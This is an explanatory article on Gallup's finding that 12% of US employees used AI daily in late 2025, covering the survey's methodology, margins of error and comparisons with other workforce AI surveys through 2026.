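# Gallup's January 2026 finding that 12% of US workers use AI daily

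## What did Gallup report in January 2026?

In January 2026 the American polling company Gallup reported that 12% of US employees used artificial intelligence (AI) at work every day, up from 10% a quarter earlier. Gallup had surveyed 22,368 working adults between October 30 and November 13, 2025. In Gallup's article *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, Andy Kemp also reported that 26% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a week and 49% never used it. The share who used it at least a few times a year was 46%, according to *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* in Becker's Hospital Review. Daily use has since risen, to 16% in August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page where Gallup keeps its latest workplace figures.

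Gallup sorts employees by how often they say they use AI in their role, and the same three labels come back in all its reports on the subject:

- **Daily users** say they use AI in their role every day.
- **Frequent users** say they use it a few times a week or more. Daily users belong to this group too.
- **Total users** say they use it a few times a year or more. This group takes in both of the others.

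Each larger group includes the smaller ones, so adding their percentages would count some workers more than once. With the 49% who answered "never", the total would be 133% of the workforce.

### One hundred workers

Subtraction separates Gallup's overlapping groups. Among 100 employees who answered in the same proportions as the whole sample, 12 used AI at work daily, 14 used it a few times a week but not daily (26 minus 12), and 20 used it less often but at least a few times a year (46 minus 26). Another 49 never used it. The remaining five or so neither answered "never" nor used AI often enough to count as total users. Because Gallup rounds each share to a whole number, any of these subtractions can be off by as much as one.

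More workers used AI at work occasionally, from a few times a year to a few times a month, than used it every day. The labels are also broad. "Total user" covers both an employee who asked a chatbot for help with three letters in a year and Andrea Tanzi, a New York investment banker who uses AI tools every day to condense documents and data sets that would otherwise take hours to review. Matt O'Brien and Linley Sanders (2026) interviewed Tanzi and other workers for *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI*, the Associated Press (AP) story on the survey.

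Gallup's three labels measure how often people use AI, not how many hours they spend with it or how much of their job it does. The daily group therefore includes both someone who asks a chatbot one question each morning and someone who works with AI from nine to five.

### What "AI at work" meant

For most of these workers in late 2025, using AI meant typing a request to a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini and getting text back. These chatbots are a form of generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request. In *AI Use at Work Rises*, the report on the previous quarter, Kemp wrote that among employees who used AI at work, more than six in ten used chatbots or virtual assistants, 36% used writing and editing tools and 14% used coding assistants.

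Gallup's definition of a daily user includes workers who use AI on their own initiative, with tools their employer didn't provide. One example is Gene Walinski, the 70-year-old in the AP story's headline, who works in the electrical department of a Home Depot store in Florida. About once an hour, he consults an AI assistant on his personal phone to answer customers' questions about supplies he doesn't know well. O'Brien and Sanders write that Home Depot neither asked him to do this nor tried to stop him.

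Gallup separately measures organizational adoption, the share of employees who say their organization has integrated AI tools. In the fall 2025 survey, 38% said it had, 41% said it had not, and 21% did not know. Kemp described these results as close to the previous quarter's.

More employees said they used AI at work (46%) than said their organization had introduced it (38%). Employees who use AI on their phones, as Walinski does, may account for some of the difference. But the 21% who did not know complicate the comparison, because some of them probably work for organizations that have introduced AI. Kemp had offered both explanations in the previous quarter's report, saying that some employees use personal tools and some use AI without knowing their organization's strategy. The percentages alone cannot show how much each contributes.

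### Where the figures started

Gallup first measured AI use at work in the second quarter of 2023, about half a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. At the time, 21% of employees used AI at work and 11% used it frequently, according to Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*. Tech.co's *Poll* puts daily use in 2023 at 4%.

The share of employees who use AI daily rose from 10% to 12% in the last quarter. That is an increase of two percentage points, which is the difference between the two percentages, and an increase of one fifth relative to the earlier share. Since 2023, the share has risen from 4% to 12%, an increase of eight points and a tripling. About seven in eight employees still did not use AI daily, so "tripled" and "eight points" can leave rather different impressions of how common daily use is, though both are correct.

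The table shows each survey's results per 100 workers, calculated by the same subtraction as before. The bottom row combines workers who never used AI with the few who used it less than a few times a year.

| Of every 100 employees | Spring 2023 | Second quarter 2025 | August 2025 | Fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI at work daily | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| A few times a week, not daily | 7 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
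| Less often, but at least a few times a year | 10 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| Hardly ever or never | 79 | 60 | 55 | 54 |

Between the first column and the last, the two middle groups doubled and the daily group tripled. Daily users made up roughly one in five total users in 2023 and about one in four by the fall of 2025.

Daily use rose unevenly. Kate Den Houter, in *AI in the Workplace*, reported for Gallup that nearly seven in ten employees never used AI in their role and about one in ten used it at least weekly, and that neither figure had changed much between 2023 and 2024. By Gallup's count, daily use was also still 4% in 2024, then doubled to 8% within twelve months. Nearly all of the rise from 4% to 12% therefore came in about a year and a half, between the spring of 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the share who answered "never" fell by about 20 points, to 49%. Use was flat in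 the first year and rose steeply in the second, a difference obscured by Kemp's phrase "a gradual increase since 2023".

The most recent change, from August to the fall, differed from the earlier ones. Total users went from 45% to 46%, which Kemp treats as no change, while frequent users rose from 23% to 26%. Out of every 100 workers, two more used AI daily, one more used it a few times a week, and two fewer used it occasionally. Kemp interprets this as existing users starting to use AI slightly more often. The figures fit that interpretation, but they are totals for the whole workforce at two points in time, so we can't tell from them which individuals moved between groups. Chance in sampling could also explain part of a shift of one or two points.

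### Who published the figures, and when

George Gallup founded Gallup in 1935 as the American Institute of Public Opinion. It is now a private, employee-owned analytics and advisory company in Washington, D.C., whose business includes management and workplace consulting, according to Gallup's *Media Center*. The AI figures come from its Workforce survey, a quarterly web survey of adults who work full or part time for organizations. Gallup draws respondents from the Gallup Panel, a standing pool of people it recruits by random sampling.

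The January report reflects Gallup's consulting business. After the percentages, Kemp advises employers to base decisions about AI on a clear understanding of how it applies to different roles, including roles far from the people who decide. An invitation to learn more about leading AI adoption appears below the text. Gallup therefore has a commercial interest in the subject it measures. It is hard to say whether that interest would affect the numbers, or in which direction, because employers could take a high figure as a sign that AI matters and a low one as a sign that their staff need help with it.

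Becker's Hospital Review dates Gallup's report to January 25, 2026. The AP story appeared the same day, and other outlets republished it with different headlines. Fortune featured Walinski in its headline, while The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same text under the plainer title *How Americans are using AI at work* (2026). O'Brien and Sanders led with the 12% of workers who use AI daily and rounded the other figures, describing frequent users as "roughly one-quarter" of workers and total users as "nearly half". They also gave the survey dates, the number of respondents and the margin of sampling error, which was plus or minus one percentage point for the full sample.

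O'Brien and Sanders's story draws on more than one survey. The finding that about six in ten AI users rely on chatbots comes from another 2025 Gallup Workforce survey, as do the results on whether workers expect to lose their jobs to new technology. They mark both as separate, but a hurried reader could easily assume every percentage comes from the fall survey.

Gallup published the report about ten weeks after the survey ended. It began the next round on February 4, 2026, ten days after publication. In *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, Kemp reported daily use of 13% in that round and confirmed the fall figure of 46% for total users.

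## How was the survey done, and how exact is the 12%?

The 12% comes from a survey of 22,368 members of the Gallup Panel, who did not volunteer for a survey about AI. Gallup has been recruiting the panel since 2004, and people can join only by invitation. According to *How Does the Gallup Panel Work?*, Gallup finds people to invite by calling random landline and cellphone numbers (random-digit dialing) and by contacting households at random addresses (address-based sampling). The panel has about 100,000 members, and Gallup can reach about 80,000 of them by email.

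The Workforce survey runs on the web without an interviewer, so in practice it depends on panel members who have email. Its fall sample is more than a quarter the size of that group, which also includes retirees and others without jobs.

Gallup (2022) reported that about 10% of the people it invites to its panel typically join, and that about 40% of members complete a 15-minute survey when given a week. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only about four in every 100 people Gallup first approaches answer a given survey, before accounting for members who leave the panel. The fall survey stayed open for two weeks, so its response rate may have been different.

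People who hang up on pollsters and rarely open email may also be less likely to use a chatbot at work. If so, the panel contains too many AI users. This is a guess that the survey can't test, because nobody knows how the people who declined would have answered.

### Random invitations and opt-in panels

Many online surveys instead use opt-in panels, which people can join on their own, often after seeing an advertisement. Companies also recruit panel members from lists, such as an airline's loyalty program. Gallup explains on its methodology blog that each person's chance of selection is known with random recruitment but unknown with an opt-in panel. Statisticians use those chances to calculate how far a sample is likely to differ from the population, so the standard formula for the margin of error doesn't apply to opt-in panels.

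Gallup's experiments also found that opt-in respondents answer "yes" more readily and are much more likely to rush or give inconsistent answers. An opt-in survey about AI could be further skewed because people who fill in online questionnaires for small rewards may use online tools more than others of the same age and education. Demographic adjustments would not correct for that.

AI has also made fake survey respondents harder to catch. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) cites research by Westwood showing that programs built on language models can pass standard attention checks at extremely high rates. Christos Makridis, an economist at Gallup, takes this as a reason to prefer panels that recruit at random. Gallup's panel has some protection because people who join by mail need a one-time code from their invitation.

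Gallup has an interest in praising its own panel, although it also uses opt-in samples for some research and defends them as suitable for certain purposes. Its argument about known chances is sound but applies only to the invitations, which Gallup sends at random. People still choose whether to take part, and perhaps four in 100 do, so self-selection remains a problem for Gallup too, though a smaller one than for a panel that anyone can join.

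### Who counts as an employee

The survey covers only adults who work "for organizations", so it appears to leave out people who work only for themselves, such as freelance translators. Gallup's statement of its methods does not mention the self-employed, so borderline cases are unclear. For example, a consultant who is the only employee of a company she owns could reasonably say that she works for an organization or that she doesn't.

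The 12% therefore covers only employees. It probably leaves out freelance programmers and writers who use AI all day, as well as self-employed roofers and hairdressers who never use it. Including them could raise or lower the figure.

### The question and its seven answers

Gallup first tells respondents that AI means a computer that "does or enhances a task that is normally performed by a person". It then asks, "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role?" This wording comes from *The Politics of AI*, in which Bloom and Makridis (2026) analyzed the individual responses. Respondents choose one of seven answers, which the table matches to Gallup's labels.

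| Answer | How Gallup labels the employee | Share in fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Daily, frequent and total user | 12% |
| A few times a week | Frequent and total user | 14% |
| A few times a month, or a few times a year | Total user | 20% |
| Once a year, or less often than once a year | None of the three | About 5% |
| Never | None of the three | 49% |

The fourth row is the roughly 5% of workers who were neither total users nor "never", such as an employee who tried a chatbot at work once last spring. Because of rounding, the true figure could be anywhere from 4% to 6%. It may also include a few stray responses, since Bloom and Makridis's scoring has a joint category for "never" and "other".

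Both economics papers place these rare users in the "never" group. By that rule, 54% of employees in the fall survey would count as never using AI, instead of 49%.

Taken literally, Gallup's definition of AI covers a spreadsheet that adds up a column or a program that checks spelling, because people used to do both tasks by hand. Nearly every office worker would then be a daily user. But about half of employees answered "never", so most respondents evidently had something narrower in mind, probably chatbots, which most AI users at work name. The definition also isn't limited to generative AI, which matters for comparisons with surveys that ask only about generative AI.

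The 12% is the share of employees who say they use AI every day, and respondents decide for themselves what counts as AI. Two colleagues who use the same software could honestly give different answers. The figure could also rise as more people recognize the AI in their tools, even if the way they work doesn't change.

### Weighting the answers

Some groups respond to surveys more than others, so even a random sample ends up with too many people from those groups. Gallup corrects for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one. The weights make the sample match national figures for gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. Those figures come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate.

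Suppose, using made-up numbers, that college graduates are 60% of the respondents but only 40% of the population, and that 18% of graduates and 8% of non-graduates use AI daily. A plain count would put daily use at 14%. To match the population, a pollster would count each graduate as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half, which would lower the result to 12%.

Adjusting for six characteristics takes several rounds. Gallup usually does this by raking, which means correcting the sample for one characteristic at a time and repeating the cycle until the sample matches all the targets. Before raking, Gallup gives each panel member a base weight that reflects their chance of selection. Those chances differ, partly because Gallup aims some of its mailings at households likely to include a young or Hispanic adult. People under 30, Black and Hispanic members, and people with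 no more than a high school education leave the panel at higher rates, so Gallup has to keep replacing them.

Gallup's description says that its weighting targets come from figures for all adults, not just those with jobs. Applying these targets directly to a sample of workers would give people of retirement age too much weight. The results suggest that Gallup avoids this, perhaps by weighting a wider sample before removing people without jobs. Men make up 53% of Makridis's weighted sample of workers aged 20 to 65, which fits the workforce better than the adult population, where women are the majority. Bloom and Makridis also describe the weights as making the sample representative of the national workforce.

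Weighting corrects only for the characteristics it includes. If panel members are keener on technology than other people of the same age, sex, race, education and region, the weighted figure is still too high.

### The margin of error for the 12%

Gallup's margin of error of one percentage point for the full sample applies to results near 50%, where sampling error is largest. The margin for 12% is smaller, but Gallup does not publish it, so the figures below are calculations from its sample size and method.

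If Gallup had drawn a simple random sample and left it unweighted, the 95% margin would be:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 22,368) = 0.0043, or about ±0.4 percentage points

Weighting makes the result less certain because when one respondent counts as three people, any chance error in that answer also counts three times. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, the number by which weighting and similar features multiply the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. *Which Roles Use AI More Frequently in U.S. Workplaces?* (Kemp, 2026), a republished version of the January report, gave a design effect of 2.26 for the fall survey. This means the 22,368 weighted responses are about as informative as 9,900 from a simple random sample.

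Multiplying the 0.43-point margin by about 1.5, the square root of the design effect, gives about ±0.6 points, so the 95% range for daily use is about 11.4% to 12.6%. The same calculation for a result of 50% gives ±0.99 points, which agrees with Gallup's published figure of one point.

Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in its next survey, in February 2026, and put the margin at ±0.9 points, according to Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026). A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±0.64 points. Gallup's margin is 1.4 times as large, so the variance was roughly double that of a simple random sample, much as in the fall.

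The 22,368 people may not all have answered the question about AI. Makridis writes that the AI questions received roughly 10,000 responses each quarter. His table fits that number for 2023 and 2024 but shows 52,729 responses over the three surveys of 2025, or about 17,600 per survey, from workers aged 20 to 65. The margin of error for the 12% would be ±0.7 points with 17,600 responses and about ±1.0 with 10,000.

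Rounding adds almost as much uncertainty as sampling, because Gallup would report anything from 11.5% to 12.5% as 12%. Given both, "between 11% and 13%" is a fair description of the result. The ±0.6 does not apply to the change from one quarter to the next, which has its own margin.

Results for smaller groups are much less exact. In an industry with 1,000 respondents, a daily share of 30% would have a margin of about ±4 points if the design effect were the same. With 300 respondents, the minimum Makridis requires for the industries he charts, the margin would be nearly ±8 points.

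### AI that workers don't notice

The margin of error covers only chance in who was sampled. Gallup warns that question wording and practical difficulties can also bias a survey. One likely source of bias in a survey about AI is that people use it without knowing.

Gallup and Telescope, an organization that promotes responsible development of technology, surveyed nearly 4,000 US adults online in late 2024. In *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, Maese reported that 36% said they had used a product with AI in the past seven days, 50% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Gallup then asked about six kinds of product that commonly contain AI: virtual assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shopping. Nearly everyone (99%) had used at least one that week, and 83% had used at least four. Half of those who had said they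 used no AI had used five or six.

*How are Americans using AI*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites this study as a reason to think that AI use is higher than surveys estimate. The 12% could plausibly be too low as well. A delivery driver who follows a navigation app all day might well answer "never", although the app fits Gallup's definition. Workers who aren't sure also have no obvious answer to choose, because the seven answers that Bloom and Makridis list don't include "don't know". In the Telescope study, one adult in seven chose "not sure".

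But the study does not justify scaling up the 12%. It covered consumer products, mostly ones people use at home, and its 99% depends on counting a weather forecast as AI, which many readers of a headline about AI at work would not do either. Virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa are a better test because they respond to requests much as a chatbot does. Of the adults who said they had used no AI, 35% had used a virtual assistant that week. If employees overlook AI in their work software at a similar rate, the 12% leaves out a good deal of background use. It probably leaves out a smaller share of deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot for something.

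### Wrong answers and unclear ones

Gallup relies on employees' own reports, and they have reasons to understate or overstate their AI use. Workers whose employer forbids AI may not admit to using it, even in a web form that looks anonymous, while those whose managers keep praising AI may claim to use it more than they do. Having no interviewer probably reduces both problems, but Gallup does not check the answers against records of employees' computer use.

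Honest mistakes matter too, because they don't simply cancel out. Suppose 2% of daily users choose another answer by mistake, and 2% of everyone else chooses "daily". The second group is about seven times as large, so the errors would add about 1.8 points to the daily share and remove only about 0.2. The result would be about 1.5 points too high, more than twice the sampling margin. The 2% is invented, but any small share in a survey is open to this kind of error.

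Gallup surveys many of the same people repeatedly, so Makridis could check how consistent their answers were. Of the employees who were frequent users in one survey, 77% still were in the next one they answered, 16% had become occasional users, and 7% said they used AI once a year or less. Some of those who reported less use had surely changed jobs or lost interest, especially when a year passed between surveys. Others may have used AI just as before but described it differently.

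Gallup's question sets no period, such as the past week, so respondents have to decide what their usual habits are. A nurse who works three days a week and uses AI on each of them could choose "daily" or "a few times a week". Bloom and Makridis convert the answers to a scale on which "daily" scores 10 and "a few times a year" scores 4. The scale is useful for ranking employees, but its scores are not proportional to how often they use AI, since a daily user uses it far more than two and a half times as often as someone who uses it a few times a year.

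### How many people is 12%?

Gallup reports percentages of employees, so estimating the number of daily users requires assuming a total number of employees. An official total for all employed Americans would not quite match, because it would include the self-employed. If there were 150 million employees, a round number used for illustration, 12% would be 18 million daily users, and the sampling margin of ±0.6 points would give a range of roughly 17 to 19 million. Changing the assumed total by 10 million would change the estimate by 1.2 million, which is more than the sampling margin does.

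## How does the 12% compare with other surveys?

The closest match to Gallup's 12% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly online survey in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming track Americans' use of generative AI. In November 2025, the month Gallup closed its fall survey, 12% of workers in the RPS said they had used generative AI for their job daily in the past week. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note, reports that at least 35.2% had used it that week and 40.7% used it for work at all.

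The two surveys have similar results but differ in most other respects. Gallup surveys adults of any age who work for organizations. The RPS covers ages 18 to 64 and uses the definition of employment from the government's Current Population Survey, so it also counts people who work for themselves. Gallup asks about AI in general, while the RPS asks only about generative AI.

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) first give respondents a definition of generative AI that names ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples. Anyone who has never heard of it (about a quarter of respondents in 2024) skips the remaining questions and counts as a non-user. The others answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and those who say yes then report how many days they used it in the past week.

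A question about last week is easier to answer accurately than Gallup's, which sets no period. It also makes clear how to classify part-time workers, who count as daily users in the RPS if they used generative AI on every workday. But a manager who normally uses AI every day and didn't last Tuesday because of meetings would probably tell Gallup "daily" and would not count as a daily user in the RPS.

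The RPS recruits its respondents through Qualtrics, a commercial survey provider whose panel of about 15 million people is not a random sample. Qualtrics targets its invitations so that respondents resemble the population in age, education, income and other traits. It drops people who finish in less than half the typical time or who won't promise to give their best answers. Bick and his co-authors then weight the remaining responses by occupation as well as the usual demographic characteristics. The AI questions typically get 5,000 to 6,000 responses, perhaps 4,000 of them from people with jobs. In a random sample of that size, 12% would have a margin of error of about one point before weighting, but that is only a rough guide for an opt-in panel.

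Gallup has the better sample, but the RPS arguably has the better question. Because the two surveys have different faults, their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be if they shared the same ones. Still, the exact match is partly luck. The RPS leaves out workers over 64, which probably raises its figure because older workers use generative AI less, but it also leaves out other kinds of AI, which lowers it.

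The weekly figures look further apart, at 35.2% in the RPS and 26% for Gallup's frequent users, but most of that gap comes from the threshold. The RPS counts anyone who used generative AI on at least one day in the week, whereas Gallup's frequent users are those who report using AI "a few times a week" or more. In November 2024, Bick and colleagues found that about 45% of people who had used generative AI during the week, but not every day, had used it on only one day. If the same proportion held a year later, people who used it on only one day made up about 10 of the 35 percentage points. Excluding them lowers the RPS figure to roughly 25%, within a point or so of Gallup's.

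### The gap in 2024

A year earlier, the two surveys gave very different figures. Gallup found that 4% of workers used AI daily in the spring of 2024. The first RPS release that year found that one worker in nine, or 11%, used generative AI daily, according to CFO Dive. The February 2025 version of the RPS paper, which pooled the August and November 2024 surveys, put daily use at 9.0%, and another version by Bick and colleagues put it at 10%.

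The gap between the Gallup and RPS figures shrank from five points or more to nothing. Many of the differences between the surveys can't explain this, because they didn't change. The RPS left out people over 64 in both 2024 and 2025. Gallup used the broader definition of AI throughout, which should have made its figure higher, if anything.

The survey dates explain some of the gap. Gallup's 4% is from the spring, while the RPS figures are mostly from the late summer and fall, and use was growing. Gallup's daily share reached 8% in the second quarter of 2025. If it rose steadily between those two points, it would have been around 6% in November 2024, which would reduce the gap to about three points.

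The online panel may explain more of the difference between the surveys. If members of opt-in panels are keener on online tools than other people, their use would be furthest ahead when a technology is new, and the gap would shrink as others caught up. This fits the figures, though nobody has shown that it happened. Some people who used ChatGPT in 2024 may also not have thought of it when Gallup asked about "artificial intelligence", while seeing it named in the RPS may have reminded them. That effect would also have faded as people came to use the two terms almost interchangeably.

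Bick and colleagues checked their panel in two ways, with conflicting results. The first check compared it with a survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organization that recruits people by mail and includes some without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of adults under 65 in Pew's survey had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29% who reported using it in the RPS later that year. The similarity is reassuring about the panel, but it concerns any use of ChatGPT, at home or at work, so it provides little evidence about daily use.

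For the second check, the economists put their own questions to a different online panel in December 2024, through the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes. The share of workers who used generative AI for their job was almost the same as in the RPS (27.1% against 26.5%), but the share who used it every workday was lower (6.6% against 9.0%). Both samples included thousands of workers, so a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Measured daily use evidently depends on the panel even when the question is the same, and the 6.6% figure is close to the 6% estimated above for Gallup.

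The RPS totals for 2024 have also changed. In the early 2025 paper, 26.5% of workers used generative AI for their job. In the current series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), the share is 33.3% for the third quarter of 2024 and 31.0% for the fourth. A revision of about five points is far larger than any sampling margin.

Two quite different surveys support the 12% figure for late 2025, but their starting figures for daily use are much further apart. In the RPS, daily use grew by about a third in the year to November 2025, from roughly 9%, so the claim that it has tripled rests on Gallup's series alone. Allen's note gives the impression that the surveys still disagree because it compares the RPS figure for November with Gallup's 8% from mid-2025. The November figure should be compared with Gallup's fall figure.

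### Daily users as a share of all users

Surveys define an AI user differently, and a looser definition produces a higher total. One way around this is to compare the share of each survey's users who use AI daily. In Gallup's fall survey, 46% of workers counted as users and 12% used AI daily, so 26% of users were daily users. In the RPS, the corresponding figures were 40.7% and 12%, so the share was 29%.

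A third survey, reported in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), covered about 25,100 people in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. It repeated several RPS questions word for word but used a different company's panel and included people over 65. About a third (33%) of those who used generative AI at work did so five days a week. The paper puts total use at the end of 2025 in the mid-to-high 30s in percentage terms, and a third of that is about 12% of all workers.

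The date of the 33% is less certain than the figure. Allen gives it as December 2025, but the paper's appendix reports it in a passage that begins with the December 2024 round. If it belongs to 2024, it should be compared with the RPS result from that year, when 34% of people who used generative AI at work used it every workday. The main text also gives the share as "roughly one-third" without tying it to a round, so the proportion may not have changed much.

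In its March 2026 Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, the U.S. Census Bureau asked workers whether they had used AI for any of 11 job tasks, such as writing or searching for technical help. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% had, and that 24% of those people had used it every day in the last week. Multiplied together, these give 13% of all workers. Gallup's own February 2026 survey also found 13% using AI daily, with 28% frequent users and 50% total users, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The Census Bureau's result is probably the best outside support for Gallup's level, because the Bureau, like Gallup, asked about AI in general and the two surveys were only weeks apart.

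In the four surveys, 24% to 33% of the people who use AI at work use it every day. These results agree fairly well, given that the surveys define users differently. The share is lower in the surveys that include more occasional users. The Census Bureau counts anyone who has ever used AI for one of the 11 tasks, including the 30% of them who hadn't used it in the last week. Gallup counts people who use it a few times a year. The RPS and Hartley's survey ask whether people *use* generative AI for their job, and someone who tried it twice last winter would probably say no.

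### Pew's 21%

In September 2025, Pew found that 21% of US workers did at least some of their work with AI. Its headline, "About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job", seems to contradict Gallup, which found the month before that 45% of workers used AI. Pew surveyed 5,010 workers from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, according to the survey research firm SSRS, so its sample doesn't explain the difference.

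Gallup asks workers how often they use AI, while Pew Research Center asks how much of their work is done with it. In Pew's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*, 2% of workers said all or most of their work was done with AI, 19% said some of it was, and 65% said not much or none. Another 12% had not heard or read anything about AI use in the workplace.

Pew's 65% combines people who never use AI with people who use it a little. One of Gallup's daily users who asks only a quick question each day could truthfully answer "not much", while someone who uses AI once a month to draft a long report might answer "some". Pew's 21% therefore can't be converted into a frequency. It falls between Gallup's figures for daily and frequent use, but it doesn't necessarily cover the same people.

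If both surveys are right, more than half of the workers Gallup counted as AI users in 2025 would have told Pew that AI did little or none of their work. That is plausible because many of them used it only a few times a month or year.

### Higher and lower figures in 2026

By August 2026, Gallup's daily share had reached 16%. A month earlier, a poll by the business news channel CNBC and the online survey company SurveyMonkey had found that 29% of workers used AI daily, almost twice Gallup's share. That total included 21% who used it several times a day and 8% who used it once a day (SurveyMonkey, 2026). Another 34% used it less often, and 37% never used it.

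Sampling error can't explain a 13-point difference. The poll had 1,686 respondents, including students, according to CIO Dive. Even if only 1,000 had been workers, the margin of error for a random sample would have been about three points. The threshold doesn't explain the difference either, since both figures are for daily use.

Recruitment may partly explain why the CNBC poll found more AI use. For a separate project, the *AI Sentiment Study* (2025), SurveyMonkey used an online panel without random selection. If the CNBC poll did the same, it may have reached too many AI users. But the RPS also lacks random selection, and Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that only 45% of workers in that survey used generative AI for their job in May 2026. In the CNBC poll, 63% used AI at work at least occasionally.

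The answer options may also matter. SurveyMonkey reports two levels of daily use, "multiple times a day" and "once a day", while Gallup offers a single "daily" at the end of a list of seven. People often treat the middle of a list as the normal answer, so splitting daily use into two options can lead more people to choose one of them. The size of any such effect here is unknown.

SurveyMonkey's poll found more AI users than the other surveys and more frequent use among them. Of its AI users, 46% used AI daily, compared with 30% in Gallup's August survey (16 out of 53) and 24% to 33% in the surveys above. Until another survey comes close, SurveyMonkey's 29% for daily use looks like an outlier, and Gallup's 16% is the safer figure for the summer of 2026. CIO Dive's summary sharpened the contrast further by describing the middle 34% as people who use AI "a few times a week". SurveyMonkey's own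 description is "a few times a week or less often", which includes people who rarely use AI.

Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, has a stronger sample but asks a different question. It works with the polling company Ipsos, which, like Pew, recruits its panel from random addresses. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,032 adults who had used an AI service in the past week how many days they had used one. Of these adults, 34% said one day, 49% said two to five, and 16% said six or seven.

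That 16% measures something different from Gallup's 16%, because it is a share of past-week users rather than all workers and covers use for any purpose. It would also miss most people who use AI only at work, since someone who used ChatGPT every day from Monday to Friday would be counted in the two-to-five-day group. Epoch AI found that only half of employed past-week users relied on AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, and warned that its results were not directly comparable with Pew's.

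The poll has since changed in a way that should make comparison easier. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a monthly survey, begun in October, whose scale stops at "5 or more days", so someone who uses AI every day of a normal working week now falls in the top category. The new survey will still cover more people than Gallup's because it defines work as anything done to earn money, including freelance jobs and informal businesses.

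In July, Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed adults about ten work tasks. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that, among workers who perform a given task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing computer systems or software. Those percentages look high next to Gallup's because each excludes workers whose jobs don't include the task. For example, a bus driver who doesn't use AI daily lowers Gallup's figure but has no effect on Epoch AI's 57%.

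Gallup has published a second, lower set of figures, from a study with The Families & Workers Fund and Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that works on employment and training. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reported that 28% of employees in the study used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. Gallup presented the study on October 6 in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026). Two months earlier, the Gallup Workforce survey found that 32% of employees used AI at least a few times a week, which is a stricter test than "at least weekly" and should have given a lower number.

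The most obvious explanation is the date of the interviews. The study ran over two years, and answers from early 2026 would fit much better with the February 2026 Workforce survey, which found that 28% of workers used AI frequently and 50% used it at all. Different wording could also have contributed. Even surveys from the same pollster can differ by several points, so a similar gap between different pollsters may not reflect a real difference in AI use.

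*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses another threshold, which is using AI for work at least once a month. In its Northeastern University survey that summer, 45% of workers met that threshold. The survey recruited participants online without random sampling.

In the table, only the rows for daily use among all workers are direct checks on Gallup's 12%. Of those, the 2026 rows need to be compared with Gallup's figures from the same year.

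| Survey | Population | Technology | Threshold | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Workers with a main job | AI | At least some work done with AI | September 2025 | 21% |
| Gallup Workforce survey | Employees of organizations | AI | Daily | October–November 2025 | 12% |
| RPS | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI | Every workday last week | November 2025 | 12% |
| Hartley and colleagues | Workers aged 18 and over | Generative AI | Five days a week | December 2025, by Allen's dating | 33% of users, or about 12% of workers |
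| U.S. Census Bureau | Workers | AI | Every day last week | March 2026 | 24% of users, or about 13% of workers |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | Adults who used AI in the past week | Consumer AI services, for any purpose | Six or seven days | March 2026 | 16% |
| CNBC and SurveyMonkey | Workers | AI | Once a day or more | July 2026 | 29% |
| Lazer and colleagues | Workers, including self-employed and gig workers | AI | At least monthly | June–August 2026 | 45% |
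| Gallup Workforce survey | Employees of organizations | AI | Daily | August 2026 | 16% |
| Gallup and Jobs for the Future | Employees | AI | At least weekly | Published October 2026 | 28% |

### Why 18% of firms and 78% of the workforce can both be right

Results vary much more among surveys of employers than among surveys of workers. At the end of 2025, about 18% of US firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). In November, firms using AI employed about 78% of the workforce, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which surveys senior executives. Both figures appear in Allen's note, which is largely about why such gaps exist.

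Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because the surveys weight firms differently. The BTOS counts every firm equally, whether it has three employees or 100,000, while the Atlanta Fed weights firms by number of employees. This makes a big difference because US firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only 26.6% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56.2%.

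To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose 15% of firms with fewer than 50 employees use AI and 60% of larger firms do.

Share of firms using AI: (0.95 × 15%) + (0.05 × 60%) = 17%

Share of workers in those firms: (0.266 × 15%) + (0.734 × 60%) = 48%

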